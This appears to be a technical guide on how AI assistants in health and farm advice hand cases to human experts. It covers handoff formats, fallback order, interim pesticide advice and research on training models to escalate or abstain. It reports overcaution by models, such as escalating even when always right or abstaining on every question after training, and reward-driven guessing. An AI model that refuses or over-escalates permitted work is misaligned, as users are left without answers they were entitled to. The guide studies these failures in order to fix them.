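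| Rule | Answers sent | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the first reply | 165 | 140 | 25 |
| Wait for three to agree | 19 | 18 | 1 |

Using the first reply would have given the ASHAs 122 more right answers and 24 more wrong ones than waiting for three replies, a ratio of about five to one. Waiting is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a newborn's medicine, but it isn't for a list of hospitals that offer free treatment.

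The experts' errors are probably not independent either. They had similar training, and two who were neighbours discussed questions together and answered them on each other's phones during the deployment. Suppose that all the nurse-midwives share the same mistaken belief on 10% of questions, and that each is still right 85% of the time overall. A majority of three would then be right 89% of the time, and the gain would shrink from nine percentage points to four.

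A service can get the same answer as a majority vote of three experts by asking two first and a third only if those two disagree. Under the original assumptions, this takes 2.26 replies on average instead of three. When the first two agree, they are right 97% of the time.

For most questions, the assistant could send the first reply at once, labelled as one nurse-midwife's opinion, and confirm or correct it when a second reply arrives. It should hold back the first reply only when a mistake could cause serious harm, as with a dose for a baby.

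### What to send with the case

Hospitals have developed standard formats for handing patients over at every change of shift. In SBAR, the sender gives the situation (what is happening), background (what led up to it), assessment (what the sender thinks is wrong) and recommendation (what the sender wants done). *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* calls it one of the most widely used methods in healthcare. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver, in which the person taking over repeats the main points back.

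Both formats are meant for a conversation between two professionals. An assistant's message has to make sense on its own, since the officer may read it ten hours later between farm visits. The table applies both formats to the case of the maize farmer, whose product is on the national register only for cotton.

| Part | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Reply needed by 4 pm tomorrow, because the farmer plans to spray then. No sign of poisoning. |
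| Decision needed | Can this product go on maize, and at what dose? If not, which product should replace it? |
| User's own words | The voice recording, with a transcript and a translation |
| Facts known | Maize, knee-high; caterpillars in the leaves; 15-litre sprayer; product name, confirmed by the farmer; rain due in the morning |
| Facts missing | Share of plants affected; strength of the product, since the label photo is blurred |
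| Reason for escalation | The register gives no dose for maize |
| Advice already given | Don't spray this product tonight. Count the affected plants at first light. |

Urgency comes first so that an officer with six messages can see which to open. The decision comes second because officers and doctors can answer a precise question in seconds, while "please advise" makes them work out what the sender wants. Every handoff that began as speech should include the recording, for the reason shown by the "devotional song" example. With a transcript next to it, the officer only needs to listen if a word looks odd.

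Listing the missing facts saves the officer from searching for them and shows which ones the assistant asked about without success. An officer who knows why the case was escalated also knows where to look. For example, there is no point in checking the register again if it has no dose for maize. An officer who can't see the advice already given may contradict it, leaving the farmer with two instructions and no way to choose between them.

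The message should end with three buttons next to the reply box: "ask the farmer", "I don't know" and "pass to someone else". These buttons would have addressed several of the nurse-midwives' reasons for not replying. Only the service's coordinator should see who tapped "I don't know".

A read-back is also useful when the expert's answer goes back to the user. Ho and Jain explain that a CataractBot doctor who means two weeks can type little more than "2 w" and leave the wording to the assistant. That saves time, but "30" in an officer's note could mean millilitres or grams, per sprayer or per hectare. The assistant should show the officer the finished message before sending any dose, and then ask the farmer to repeat the amount.

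### Does a standard format reduce harm?

The best-known evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which followed 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after junior doctors learned I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented barely changed, which suggests the patients hadn't simply become healthier. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine.

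*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's extension to 32 hospitals. Junior doctors there reported 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handoffs, and the share of written handoffs with a good "if this happens, do that" plan rose from 24% to 73%. The harm reports came from the same doctors who had been trained, and several of the researchers own shares in a company that teaches I-PASS, although the statisticians had no link to it.

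Other results are more modest. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handoffs were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports improvement in every element at a Sudanese teaching hospital, in a health system short of supplies. That is encouraging for services in poor countries, though complete handoffs are useful only if they lead to better care.

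A format can also fail to change what people say. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* compared 110 handoffs from emergency doctors before they adopted a version of SBAR with 110 after. Doctors stated how severe the illness was in 7.3% of handoffs before and 14.5% after, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the patient's history slightly less often, and handoffs took 13 seconds longer.

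I-PASS came with training, observation and months of coaching, so the mnemonic alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. An AI assistant has an advantage here because software can block a handoff until every field has an entry, though it can't guarantee that the entries are true. If a model enters "no other symptoms" without having asked, the handoff is complete but dangerous. Each fact should therefore link to the user's message it came from, and any field without a source should read "not asked".

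### Who is responsible for the case

Starmer and colleagues define a handoff as a transfer of information and responsibility. ASHABot transferred only the information. It prompted 15 people about each question, and any of them could reasonably assume that someone else would reply.

A rota would have greatly reduced everyone's workload. The 264 questions averaged about two and a half a day. With one nurse-midwife on duty each day, each would have had two or three questions one day in fifteen, instead of four prompts every day. With two on duty, so that a second opinion was always available, each would have had a turn about once a week. Either arrangement would also have made it clear whom to call about an unanswered question.

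Some nurse-midwives might resist owning cases because they feared blame for wrong answers, and a few liked the pool because it spread the liability. These concerns are a good reason for the service to accept liability for answers that experts give in good faith, and to require only that experts respond, even if the response is "I don't know", but each case should still have an owner.

Until an expert accepts the case, the service should remain responsible for it through a named coordinator. It should tell the user this and give the coordinator's name. Telling a farmer "Your question is with Kofi, the officer on duty" rather than "we have forwarded your question" gives them someone to ask for. Ho and Jain found that naming the doctor who checked an answer added a lot to patients' trust, so the name must belong to the person who really checked it.

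### The order of fallbacks when nobody answers

Even a good rota fails when the officer on duty is ill or has no signal. The assistant then needs a list of steps to try in a fixed order, which the service writes before launch.

1. **Another expert with the same skills.** The case moves automatically when a time limit runs out, as it did after three hours at the eye hospital that Sachdeva and colleagues studied.
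2. **A less specialised worker.** A call-centre adviser can't invent a dose for maize, but can read a label with the farmer, check that the product name is right, or find a registered alternative at a nearby shop. The handoff should say which decisions this person may make.
3. **A scheduled callback.** The user gets a time and a name. A callback is useful only if it comes before the user has to act.
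4. **A reversible, low-risk step.** The assistant suggests something that will do little harm if it turns out to be wrong and that keeps other options open, such as waiting a night before spraying.
5. **Emergency services or the nearest open clinic.** This is for cases where waiting has become dangerous, even if nobody has confirmed what is wrong.

The five kinds of help are numbered in order of preference, but users shouldn't have to wait while the assistant tries each one in turn. The assistant should suggest the reversible step in its first message, while it is still looking for an expert. Emergency care comes before everything else if there is a red flag or the user gets worse while waiting.

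Time limits should be worked out backwards from the user's deadline. If the farmer needs an answer by 4 pm and the first officer starts at 7 am, that officer could have until 10 am and a second until noon. An adviser could then spend an hour looking for a registered product, leaving three hours for a callback and a trip to the shop. For a feverish baby, the same steps would have to fit into minutes, so the assistant should skip the first four steps and send the family to a clinic.

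Sometimes a more senior person is the better fallback. The ASHA with the iron syrup got her answer from a community health officer, who outranks the nurse-midwives. Senior staff have even less time, so this route suits the few cases where an error would be serious and nobody below them has replied.

### Safety-netting

Doctors often send patients home before they are sure of the diagnosis. Safety-netting is the advice they give in case they are wrong. It covers what is uncertain, how the illness should develop, which signs would mean something worse, and how and when to get help if those signs appear. Specific advice such as "If she hasn't passed urine by six this evening, take her to the clinic on Station Road" is better than "Come back if you're worried", which leaves the patient to work out what is worrying.

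Safety-netting advice tells patients what to do if their condition changes, much as the "if this happens, do that" plans in I-PASS tell clinicians. An assistant needs to give it for every case in its queue. British general practitioners teach it as a basic skill, but there is little evidence that it prevents harm. Research has mostly looked at how doctors give the advice. Serious deterioration after a consultation is rare, so a trial would need a very large number of patients to show a difference.

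Women in the PROMPTS trial learned more about danger signs but did not become significantly more likely to seek care for one, which is a reason not to expect too much from such advice. Besides knowing the sign, a woman needs somewhere to go, a way to get there and, often, someone to look after her other children, so the advice needs to cover these too.

Safety-netting can also replace a decision that the assistant should have made. When the heart patient reported chest tightness, the assistant only warned about future chest pain. The assistant should therefore check whether the user has already reported any of the warning signs and, if so, must act on them immediately.

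### Interim advice for an unverified pesticide dose

The maize farmer is in the field at dusk with a bottle, and the assistant has no dose for maize. It could send this.

> Please don't spray this product tonight. It is registered for cotton, and I can't confirm a safe dose for maize. Don't guess the amount or mix it with another product. Keep it in its own bottle, closed and away from children, food and animals. At first light, check 20 plants in different parts of the field and count how many have live caterpillars. Crush any caterpillars you find, using gloves or a stick. If anyone has swallowed the product, or feels sick, dizzy or short of breath after using it, go to the nearest health centre now and take the label with you. Wash the product off skin and eyes with plenty of clean water. Don't make anyone vomit. Kofi, the extension officer on duty, has your question and starts at 7 am.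 If you haven't heard by 10 am, call the district agriculture office.

The instruction not to spray comes first, because a farmer holding a bottle may not read the rest. The reason, that the product is for cotton, comes immediately after so the farmer can see why waiting makes sense. Without it, the farmer may suspect the assistant of being slow.

Counting caterpillars gives the farmer something useful to do and supplies a fact missing from the handoff. Crushing them protects a few plants at no cost. Neither step does harm if the officer later recommends spraying. The rain due in the morning might also have washed off a spray applied that evening, so waiting overnight does less harm than it seems to.

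The message warns about poisoning even though nobody has reported any, because the farmer may already have handled the bottle or may ignore the advice. It ends with a name, a time and another way to get help.

An extension officer and a poisons specialist should approve the wording once, in every language the service uses, and the assistant should fill in only the product, the crop, the name and the times. A model that writes new safety advice for each farmer will eventually leave out a line. A spoken version needs to be shorter and repeat the first paragraph at the end.

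### Withholding an answer or qualifying it

Suppose instead that the register does list the product for maize, but the farmer can't tell which of two strengths is in the bottle. The assistant has a likely dose but isn't sure of it. It could wait for the officer's reply before giving any dose, or give the likely one now with a warning.

People who favour withholding a doubtful answer argue that users will ignore the warning attached to it or pass the answer on without it. ASHAs said they were more inclined to rely on ASHABot than on their supervisor if the two disagreed, and over time they double-checked its answers less often. One showed an answer about a contraceptive injection to two hesitant women, and both came for the injection the next morning. That answer was sound, but the women hadn't attended the training where the ASHAs learned that the chatbot makes mistakes. Doubtful advice about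 a dose could spread through a village just as quickly, without its warning. Withholding also benefits the service, since several ASHAs said they trusted ASHABot partly because it admitted when it didn't know.

The argument for giving a qualified answer is that people who get no answer often act anyway. The farmer with caterpillars, a bottle of pesticide and an hour of daylight may spray without advice. Two-thirds of the farmers in the Ghanaian pilot had previously bought sprays from a shop without any advice. The ASHAs turned to the internet or relied on what they half remembered. An assistant that refuses to answer may avoid giving wrong advice but leave the user to make a worse decision alone.

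Which side is right depends on how many users would act before an expert answers even if the assistant gave no advice. Suppose the assistant's likely dose has a 20% chance of being wrong, every farmer who gets it will use it, and farmers who guess are wrong half the time.

| Farmers who would guess if the assistant withheld a dose | Wrong doses per 100 farmers if it withholds | Wrong doses per 100 farmers if it answers |
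|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 |
| 67% | 33 | 20 |

Above 40%, withholding leads to more wrong doses than answering. The figures are invented, and the table leaves out crop losses among farmers who wait. Counting those losses would favour answering. The table also treats all wrong doses alike. If the assistant's wrong doses tend to be too strong and the farmers' guesses too weak, withholding could still be safer for the person spraying.

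The assistant can find out which row applies by asking, "What will you do if you don't hear from the officer until morning?" A farmer who is happy to wait should wait. If the farmer will spray anyway, the assistant can reduce the harm without vouching for a number it doubts. It can give the dose for the stronger of the two products, which is the smaller dose, so that any mistake makes the spray too weak rather than too strong. It can also tell the farmer to wear gloves and long sleeves, stand upwind and keep children out of the field.

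This works because one direction of error is known to be safer. That isn't so for a product with no maize dose, or for a medicine where too little is as dangerous as too much. In those cases, the assistant should withhold the number but still give the rest of the advice. When it gives a qualified answer, it should state the condition in the same sentence as the dose, so that nobody passes on one without the other.

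### Honest waiting times

Someone deciding whether to wait needs to know how long the wait will be. Averages from answered cases are misleading. ASHABot's average wait of 59 hours covers only the 19 questions that reached a consensus, so a message promising an answer "in two to three days" would have been false for the other 245 questions.

When a service estimates reply times, it should count every escalated case, including those that nobody answered. Suppose users send 100 questions in the evening, and 60 get a reply by 10 am, 20 more by the end of the day, and 20 never get one. An honest message would be, "Most people hear by 10 tomorrow morning. About one in five don't get an answer, so if you've heard nothing by then, call this number." The user then knows when to stop waiting, though the message may sound discouraging. If the backlog grows, the service has to state a longer wait.

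An honest message from ASHABot would have said that the nurse-midwives rarely replied through the chatbot and that ASHAs should phone their supervisor about anything urgent. If the people running a service would be embarrassed to send such a message, they have a good reason to fix its rota.

A late reply may also never arrive. WhatsApp lets organisations write freely to a user only within 24 hours of that user's last message. After that, they can send only templates that WhatsApp has approved. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026) found that this limit explained most of the failed messages from a maternal health chatbot in Nigeria, and that approved templates would recover most of them. An expert's reply that takes 59 hours falls outside the window unless the user has written again in the 24 hours before it.

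The remedy is to get a template approved before launch, such as "An expert has answered your question. Reply YES to read it." The user's reply opens a new window, so the full answer can follow. The template shouldn't mention the subject of the question, because families often share phones. If the answer is urgent and the user hasn't opened the template within an hour, someone should call.

### How many referred people reach care

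When the assistant refers someone to a clinic or an office, the handoff isn't complete until that person has seen someone there. Jacaranda counts 85% of flagged mothers as reaching a hospital, but few assistants record anything comparable. A service that counts only the referrals it makes can't know whether people get help at the places it sends them.

The simplest method is to ask the user a day or two later, with an approved template where the platform requires one. Many people won't answer. Suppose a service refers 100 people, 60 reply, and 45 of those say they saw someone. Reporting 75% would assume that the other 40 saw someone at the same rate. The true figure could be from 45% to 85%. Phoning ten randomly chosen users who didn't reply, or asking the clinic for its records with the users' consent, would narrow that range more than sending all 40 another message.

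The follow-up should ask separately whether the person went, whether anyone saw them, and whether they got what they needed. Someone who travelled two hours and found the clinic shut followed the assistant's advice. Counting that person with those who stayed at home would hide a problem the service could fix by checking opening hours.

How the conversation ends probably matters too. Sehgal and colleagues had an actor phone 20 ASHAs with worries about family planning. In 15 of the calls, the ASHA left the caller to sort things out at home. Only five calls ended with a specific next step, an invitation to call again or an offer of help. When one caller asked who would look after her children while she recovered from a sterilisation, the ASHA replied that the caller's eldest daughter and in-laws would do it, without asking whether they were able or willing.

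A woman may have good reasons to decline contraception, so a call without a next step isn't always a failure. An urgent referral is different, because delay can be fatal. But many people whom an assistant sends to hospital face the same question the caller had about her children. The assistant should ask how the person will get there and who will take over at home. If nobody can, it should ask someone else to help, such as the village ASHA, when it tells the clinic to expect a patient.

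## Training a model to escalate

A service can build rules, rotas and message templates around any model, but models differ in how readily they escalate a case instead of answering it. Training can change this tendency, and a service should measure it before relying on it.

### The threshold a model already has

*Act or Escalate?* measured this tendency in eight language models, using records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save, was only a side check.

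The model read a case with a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It made a prediction, then chose in the next message whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Because the hint gives the accuracy, the test measures the model's caution separately from its knowledge of its own abilities.

The researchers compared cases with different stated accuracies and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. A model with an implicit threshold of 80% mostly escalates below that accuracy and mostly acts above it.

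| Family | Less cautious model | More cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mini: 53% | nano: 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line never falls to 50%. Such a model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right.

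GPT-5-nano escalates more readily than the larger GPT-5-mini, but in the Qwen3.5 family the larger model escalates more readily. A service that lets the model decide when to escalate could therefore overload its officers by switching from GPT-5-mini to the cheaper nano, even with the same prompt. All eight models are now old, so a service should measure its own model rather than rely on these figures.

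The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. A model that overestimates its accuracy by ten points behaves as if its threshold were ten points lower.

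### Telling the model what errors cost

If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the basic rule is to escalate when the action's chance of being right is below 75%. The researchers counted how often two models made the choice this rule requires.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
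| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason before choosing. With reasoning alone, Qwen predicted more accurately but escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. The runs with reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so small differences in the table may be noise.

Even the best result leaves about one choice in eight wrong, in a test that gave the model both the accuracy and the costs.

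### Fine-tuning on worked examples

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples that worked through the calculation. With a stated accuracy of 70% and a cost ratio of 4:1, for instance, the error rate is 30% and the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The cost of escalating is only 1, so the model should escalate. The examples covered hotels, loans and toxic comments, but not films, and used cost ratios from 2:1 to 50:1.

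The fine-tuned model then chose correctly in every case for 11 of the 12 combinations of task and wording, and in 98.3% of cases for the other. It scored 100% on films with all three wordings, so it had learned a general procedure.

Without the hint, the model's score on hotels and loans fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. At a ratio of 50:1 the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to an escalation, which is usually right. At 4:1 the threshold is 75%, so the exact accuracy matters much more, and the model chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

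The model had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate its own error rate. A farmer's question doesn't come with a stated probability, such as 91%, that the assistant's answer is right. If a service can calculate that probability from experts' past reviews, ordinary software can compare it with the threshold without any fine-tuning. The training is more useful for an agent that makes many small decisions where software can't intervene.

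### Pricing escalation

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The designer therefore has to decide how much reward each outcome gets.

The district in the earlier example gets 200 questions a day. Of these, 20 each carry a 30% risk of error, 60 carry a 10% risk and 120 carry a 2% risk. Suppose a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores −20. The table shows how many questions a model that knew these risks would learn to escalate, depending on the penalty for escalating.

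| Reward for escalating | Threshold | Questions escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 |
| −0.2 | 99% | 200 |
| −1 | 95% | 80 |
| −3 | 85% | 20 |
| −8 | 60% | 0 |

A reward of 0 for escalating puts no penalty on using the officer's time, so the model escalates at the slightest doubt. If a designer responds to complaints about the queue by setting the reward to −8, the model never escalates.

Abstention needs its own penalty. If leaving a farmer without an answer does 4 units of harm, abstaining should receive a reward of −4. With a reward of −8 for escalating, the model would then abstain on the 20 riskiest questions instead of guessing. Several recent experiments reward only a single "I don't know" response, so a model trained this way can't learn when to abstain and when to escalate.

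*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as the value of whatever happens next, such as a handoff. Abstaining is therefore worth more if an officer replies within the hour than if nobody replies. By that measure, escalating a question in the ASHABot pilot was worth little more than abstaining without a handoff, because few questions got a consensus answer.

### Everything or nothing

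Small changes in reward can have large effects in real training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options and an extra "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
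| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 10.3% |

The rewards set the chance of being right above which the model does better by answering than by abstaining. When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, this threshold is 25%. A random guess among four options already has a 25% chance of being right, so the model has no reason to abstain.

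Granite's jump from 7% to 78% probably has a similar explanation. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right. If a model with that accuracy can't tell which of its answers are right, each answer has a 47% chance of being right as far as it can tell, so the best policy switches from answering everything to answering nothing as the threshold passes 47%. Qwen started at about 67% and could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With a reward of 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it still answered. The tests used only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

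Training can also teach a model to almost never abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) shows that this happens quickly when abstentions and wrong answers get the same reward, because only a guess has a chance of earning the higher reward for a correct answer.

The usual remedy is a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, but this can fail too. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an "abstention trap". Their training method has the model answer each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more common. In one run, the model ended up abstaining on every question and could learn nothing more because all its attempts earned the same reward.

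KARL tries to avoid the trap in two stages.

1. For half of the training questions, only right answers earn a point, so abstaining is no better than being wrong. For the other half, the reward depends on the group. If any attempt is right, right answers earn 1 and everything else −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer −1.
2. After the model has improved at answering, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

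Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge questions. The table shows its results on biomedical questions, which were not part of the training.

| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| Reward for right answers only | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% |

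Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because it keeps more right answers. That makes sense if "I don't know" ends the conversation, but in a handoff an expert takes over. Compared with KARL, the fixed rewards lead to 24 more escalations and 5.5 fewer errors per 100 questions, or about 4.4 extra reviews for each error avoided. The fixed rewards are better if avoiding an error is worth 20 reviews and experts have time, but KARL may be better if the queue is nearly full.

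KARL also penalises the model for abstaining if even one of its attempts is right. If the model got a pesticide dose right once in eight attempts, it would learn to keep answering, which is reasonable in a quiz but dangerous when a farmer will act on the answer.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A fixed set of rewards trains a model to use one confidence threshold for answering. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow any target accuracy p given in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p/(1 − p), so the penalty is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%. The model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above p.

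An earlier effort to train with these rewards failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target. The researchers traced much of the problem to a routine training step that divides the rewards in each group of attempts by their standard deviation. Suppose two of four attempts are right. At a target of 50% the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and at 90% they are 1, 1, −9 and −9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both groups into 1, 1, −1 and −1, which removes the larger penalty.

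The RLEC method leaves out the division. High targets would then dominate training, because the penalty at a 99% target is 99. RLEC therefore gradually shrinks the rewards and penalties for high targets during training. Both shrink by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't move.

For a model with four billion parameters, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight sets of maths, science and knowledge questions. Accuracy therefore improved but still fell short of the 90% target. Training also never used targets above 90%, so there is little reason to trust the model at the 95% or 99.8% that a medical service might need.

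### Rewarding useful questions

Experts can also help by supplying a missing fact. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 software and database tasks, and gave AI agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. The best of four leading models at the time solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for them.

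The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask for missing facts. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of missing facts it had found. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned a general skill. But the evidence is thin because each field had only 30 test tasks.

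These rewards and penalties suit a simulated human who never gets tired. Leaving aside the final bonus, asking increases the model's expected reward whenever more than one question in four is relevant. An officer with 20 slots could therefore receive up to 14 irrelevant questions while asking still increased the model's reward. A service would need a much larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

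### Training on expert corrections

When experts review a service's answers, they produce corrections that seem ideal for training a model. Fine-tuning by Singh and colleagues at Digital Green shows that such training can teach a model some things but miss others.

Agricultural experts corrected chatbot answers to farmers' questions, which produced 11,966 questions with approved answers. Software split the answers into 110,723 separate facts, and the researchers fine-tuned models to list the facts relevant to a question. A second model turns the list into a friendly reply. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o Mini produced 50.3% of the experts' facts, up from 26.2%.

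The training doesn't teach the model when to refer a farmer to an expert. The instructions for extracting facts exclude disclaimers such as "Please consult an expert", so an expert's general referral would not reach the training data. Every training question has an answer. The main scores count the experts' facts in the reply, so a model would get no credit for escalating a question.

Referral does appear elsewhere in the system. One sample reply ends by suggesting the farmer contact the local extension officer if the pest persists, and the scoring guide for conversation gives credit for encouraging farmers to consult local experts. But a farmer can't tell from a standard closing line whether this answer is doubtful. Singh and colleagues say a responsible service needs to flag uncertain answers for expert escalation, but they leave that work to whoever deploys the model.

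Corrections could also teach escalation, since each one records whether the assistant's draft was right. The obvious method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, Llama learned this from general knowledge questions and then abstained on 87.8% of a set of school science questions, though it had answered 81.7% of them correctly before the training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues had a similar problem when about 60% of a model's responses became "I don't know", and they suggest limiting the share of "I don't know" examples to 20–30%.

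These labels also go out of date. If the service trains the model on the right answer to a question, the model may no longer need to escalate it. A service should therefore use some corrections to teach the model answers and hold out others to measure which kinds of question still need an expert after that training.

### Learning an expert's strengths from a few labels

Deciding whether to escalate also requires knowing how good the expert is. A new officer has no record, and asking every officer to answer thousands of test questions would use up the time the service is trying to save. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) presents a way to learn this from a few dozen answers per expert, using image data.

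1. For each expert, collect a small set of images, each with the correct label and the label the expert gave.
2. Train one model to turn any such set into a numerical profile of the expert, and to predict from the profile whether that expert would be right about a new image.
3. Use the model's confident predictions on unlabelled images as extra training data, and train it to make the same prediction when an image is distorted.
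4. Use the finished model to generate artificial answers from every expert for the whole collection.
5. Train a second model on these artificial answers to choose between labelling an image itself and deferring to the expert.
6. When a new expert joins, build a profile from a small set of their past answers, without retraining.

On a standard set of photographs, the AI alone was right 76.3% of the time and the experts about 82%. With 100 answers from each expert, the combined system reached about 89%, close to its accuracy with the experts' real answers to every image. An officer who handles 20 cases a day would produce 100 answers in a working week.

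But these experts were simulated. Each always recognised eight of the ten kinds of object and was always wrong about the other two. Real experts are far less consistent, and even an officer who is good with maize pests will sometimes misidentify one. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent answers in the small starting set can badly harm the results. They also used a deliberately weak AI so that deferring would be worthwhile. The combined system did worse than the AI alone when the experts recognised only two kinds of object, but better when they recognised five, so the experts don't have to be excellent.

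The method also needs correct answers to compare with the expert's. For farm advice, a panel would have to agree on the correct answers, and doing this for 100 cases per officer could take longer than the labels themselves.

### Training the model or adding a router

The alternative to training is a router, a separate program that decides whether to send the assistant's answer to the user or the case to an expert. KL-PBD, the algorithm by Saketos and colleagues, is a router that leaves the language model unchanged, so it also works with a model the service can't retrain.

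Routers can do more than compare one number with a threshold. Shaikh designed one that updates its estimate of success while the model is still writing and can stop a bad draft before it is finished. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the router chooses only among currently available experts and counts a fee for each consultation. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) tries a small model first, then a larger one, then a person. This cascade worked better than a single model on one set of medical exam questions but not on another.

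A router's main weakness is that, like KL-PBD, it may see very little of the case. A trained model reads the whole conversation, but its main weakness is that nobody can inspect its threshold for escalating or easily change it.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to state an honest confidence with each answer, which a program outside the model can compare with any threshold to decide whether to escalate. One version uses a reward much like the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 90% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

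Penalties and capacity limits should be set outside the model because they change much faster than anyone can retrain it. A model trained with an escalation reward of −1 learns to escalate as if the officer were always available. It will keep sending 80 questions a day when the officer is ill, when 25 cases are already waiting, and in a neighbouring district with half the staff. A single penalty in training also can't represent the harm of both a wrong dose and a wrong planting date.

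Software can recalculate the threshold for each question from the backlog, the number of officers on duty and the harm an error would do. It can then compare the estimated accuracy with the threshold directly, or put the threshold in the prompt, as RLEC does. The direct comparison is safer, because RLEC fell well short of its own target, and it leaves a checkable record. Training is better used for skills that don't depend on the queue, such as recognising red flags, noticing missing facts and stating confidence accurately. If the officer falls ill, the coordinator only has to set that day's capacity to zero.

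## Testing whether the handoffs work

A service that has chosen its model, threshold and rota still has to find out whether people who need an expert get one in time. Before launch, it can check the assistant's decisions against cases with known answers. After launch, it has to follow real users until they get help or give up.

### Four measures and 1,000 contacts

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when few contacts are urgent, as at Crisis Text Line. Four other measures are more useful.

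- The share of necessary cases escalated, which medicine calls sensitivity.
- The share of unnecessary cases kept back, which medicine calls specificity.
- A cost-weighted score, which multiplies the number of missed escalations by the harm each one does and adds the cost of the unnecessary escalations. Lower is better.
- The share of necessary cases caught within expert capacity, which counts only those an expert has time to see.

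Suppose 1,000 contacts arrive in one week, 20 of them urgent, and the assistant decides correctly in 90% of both urgent and non-urgent cases. It escalates 18 of the 20 urgent cases, but also 98 of the other 980, so fewer than one in six of its 116 escalations is urgent. If it decided correctly in 98% of the non-urgent cases instead, it would escalate only about 38 cases, almost half of them urgent.

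The table adds an assistant that escalates more of the urgent cases but also more of the others. Each unnecessary escalation carries a penalty of 1, and the experts have time for 40 cases a week, which they take in order of arrival.

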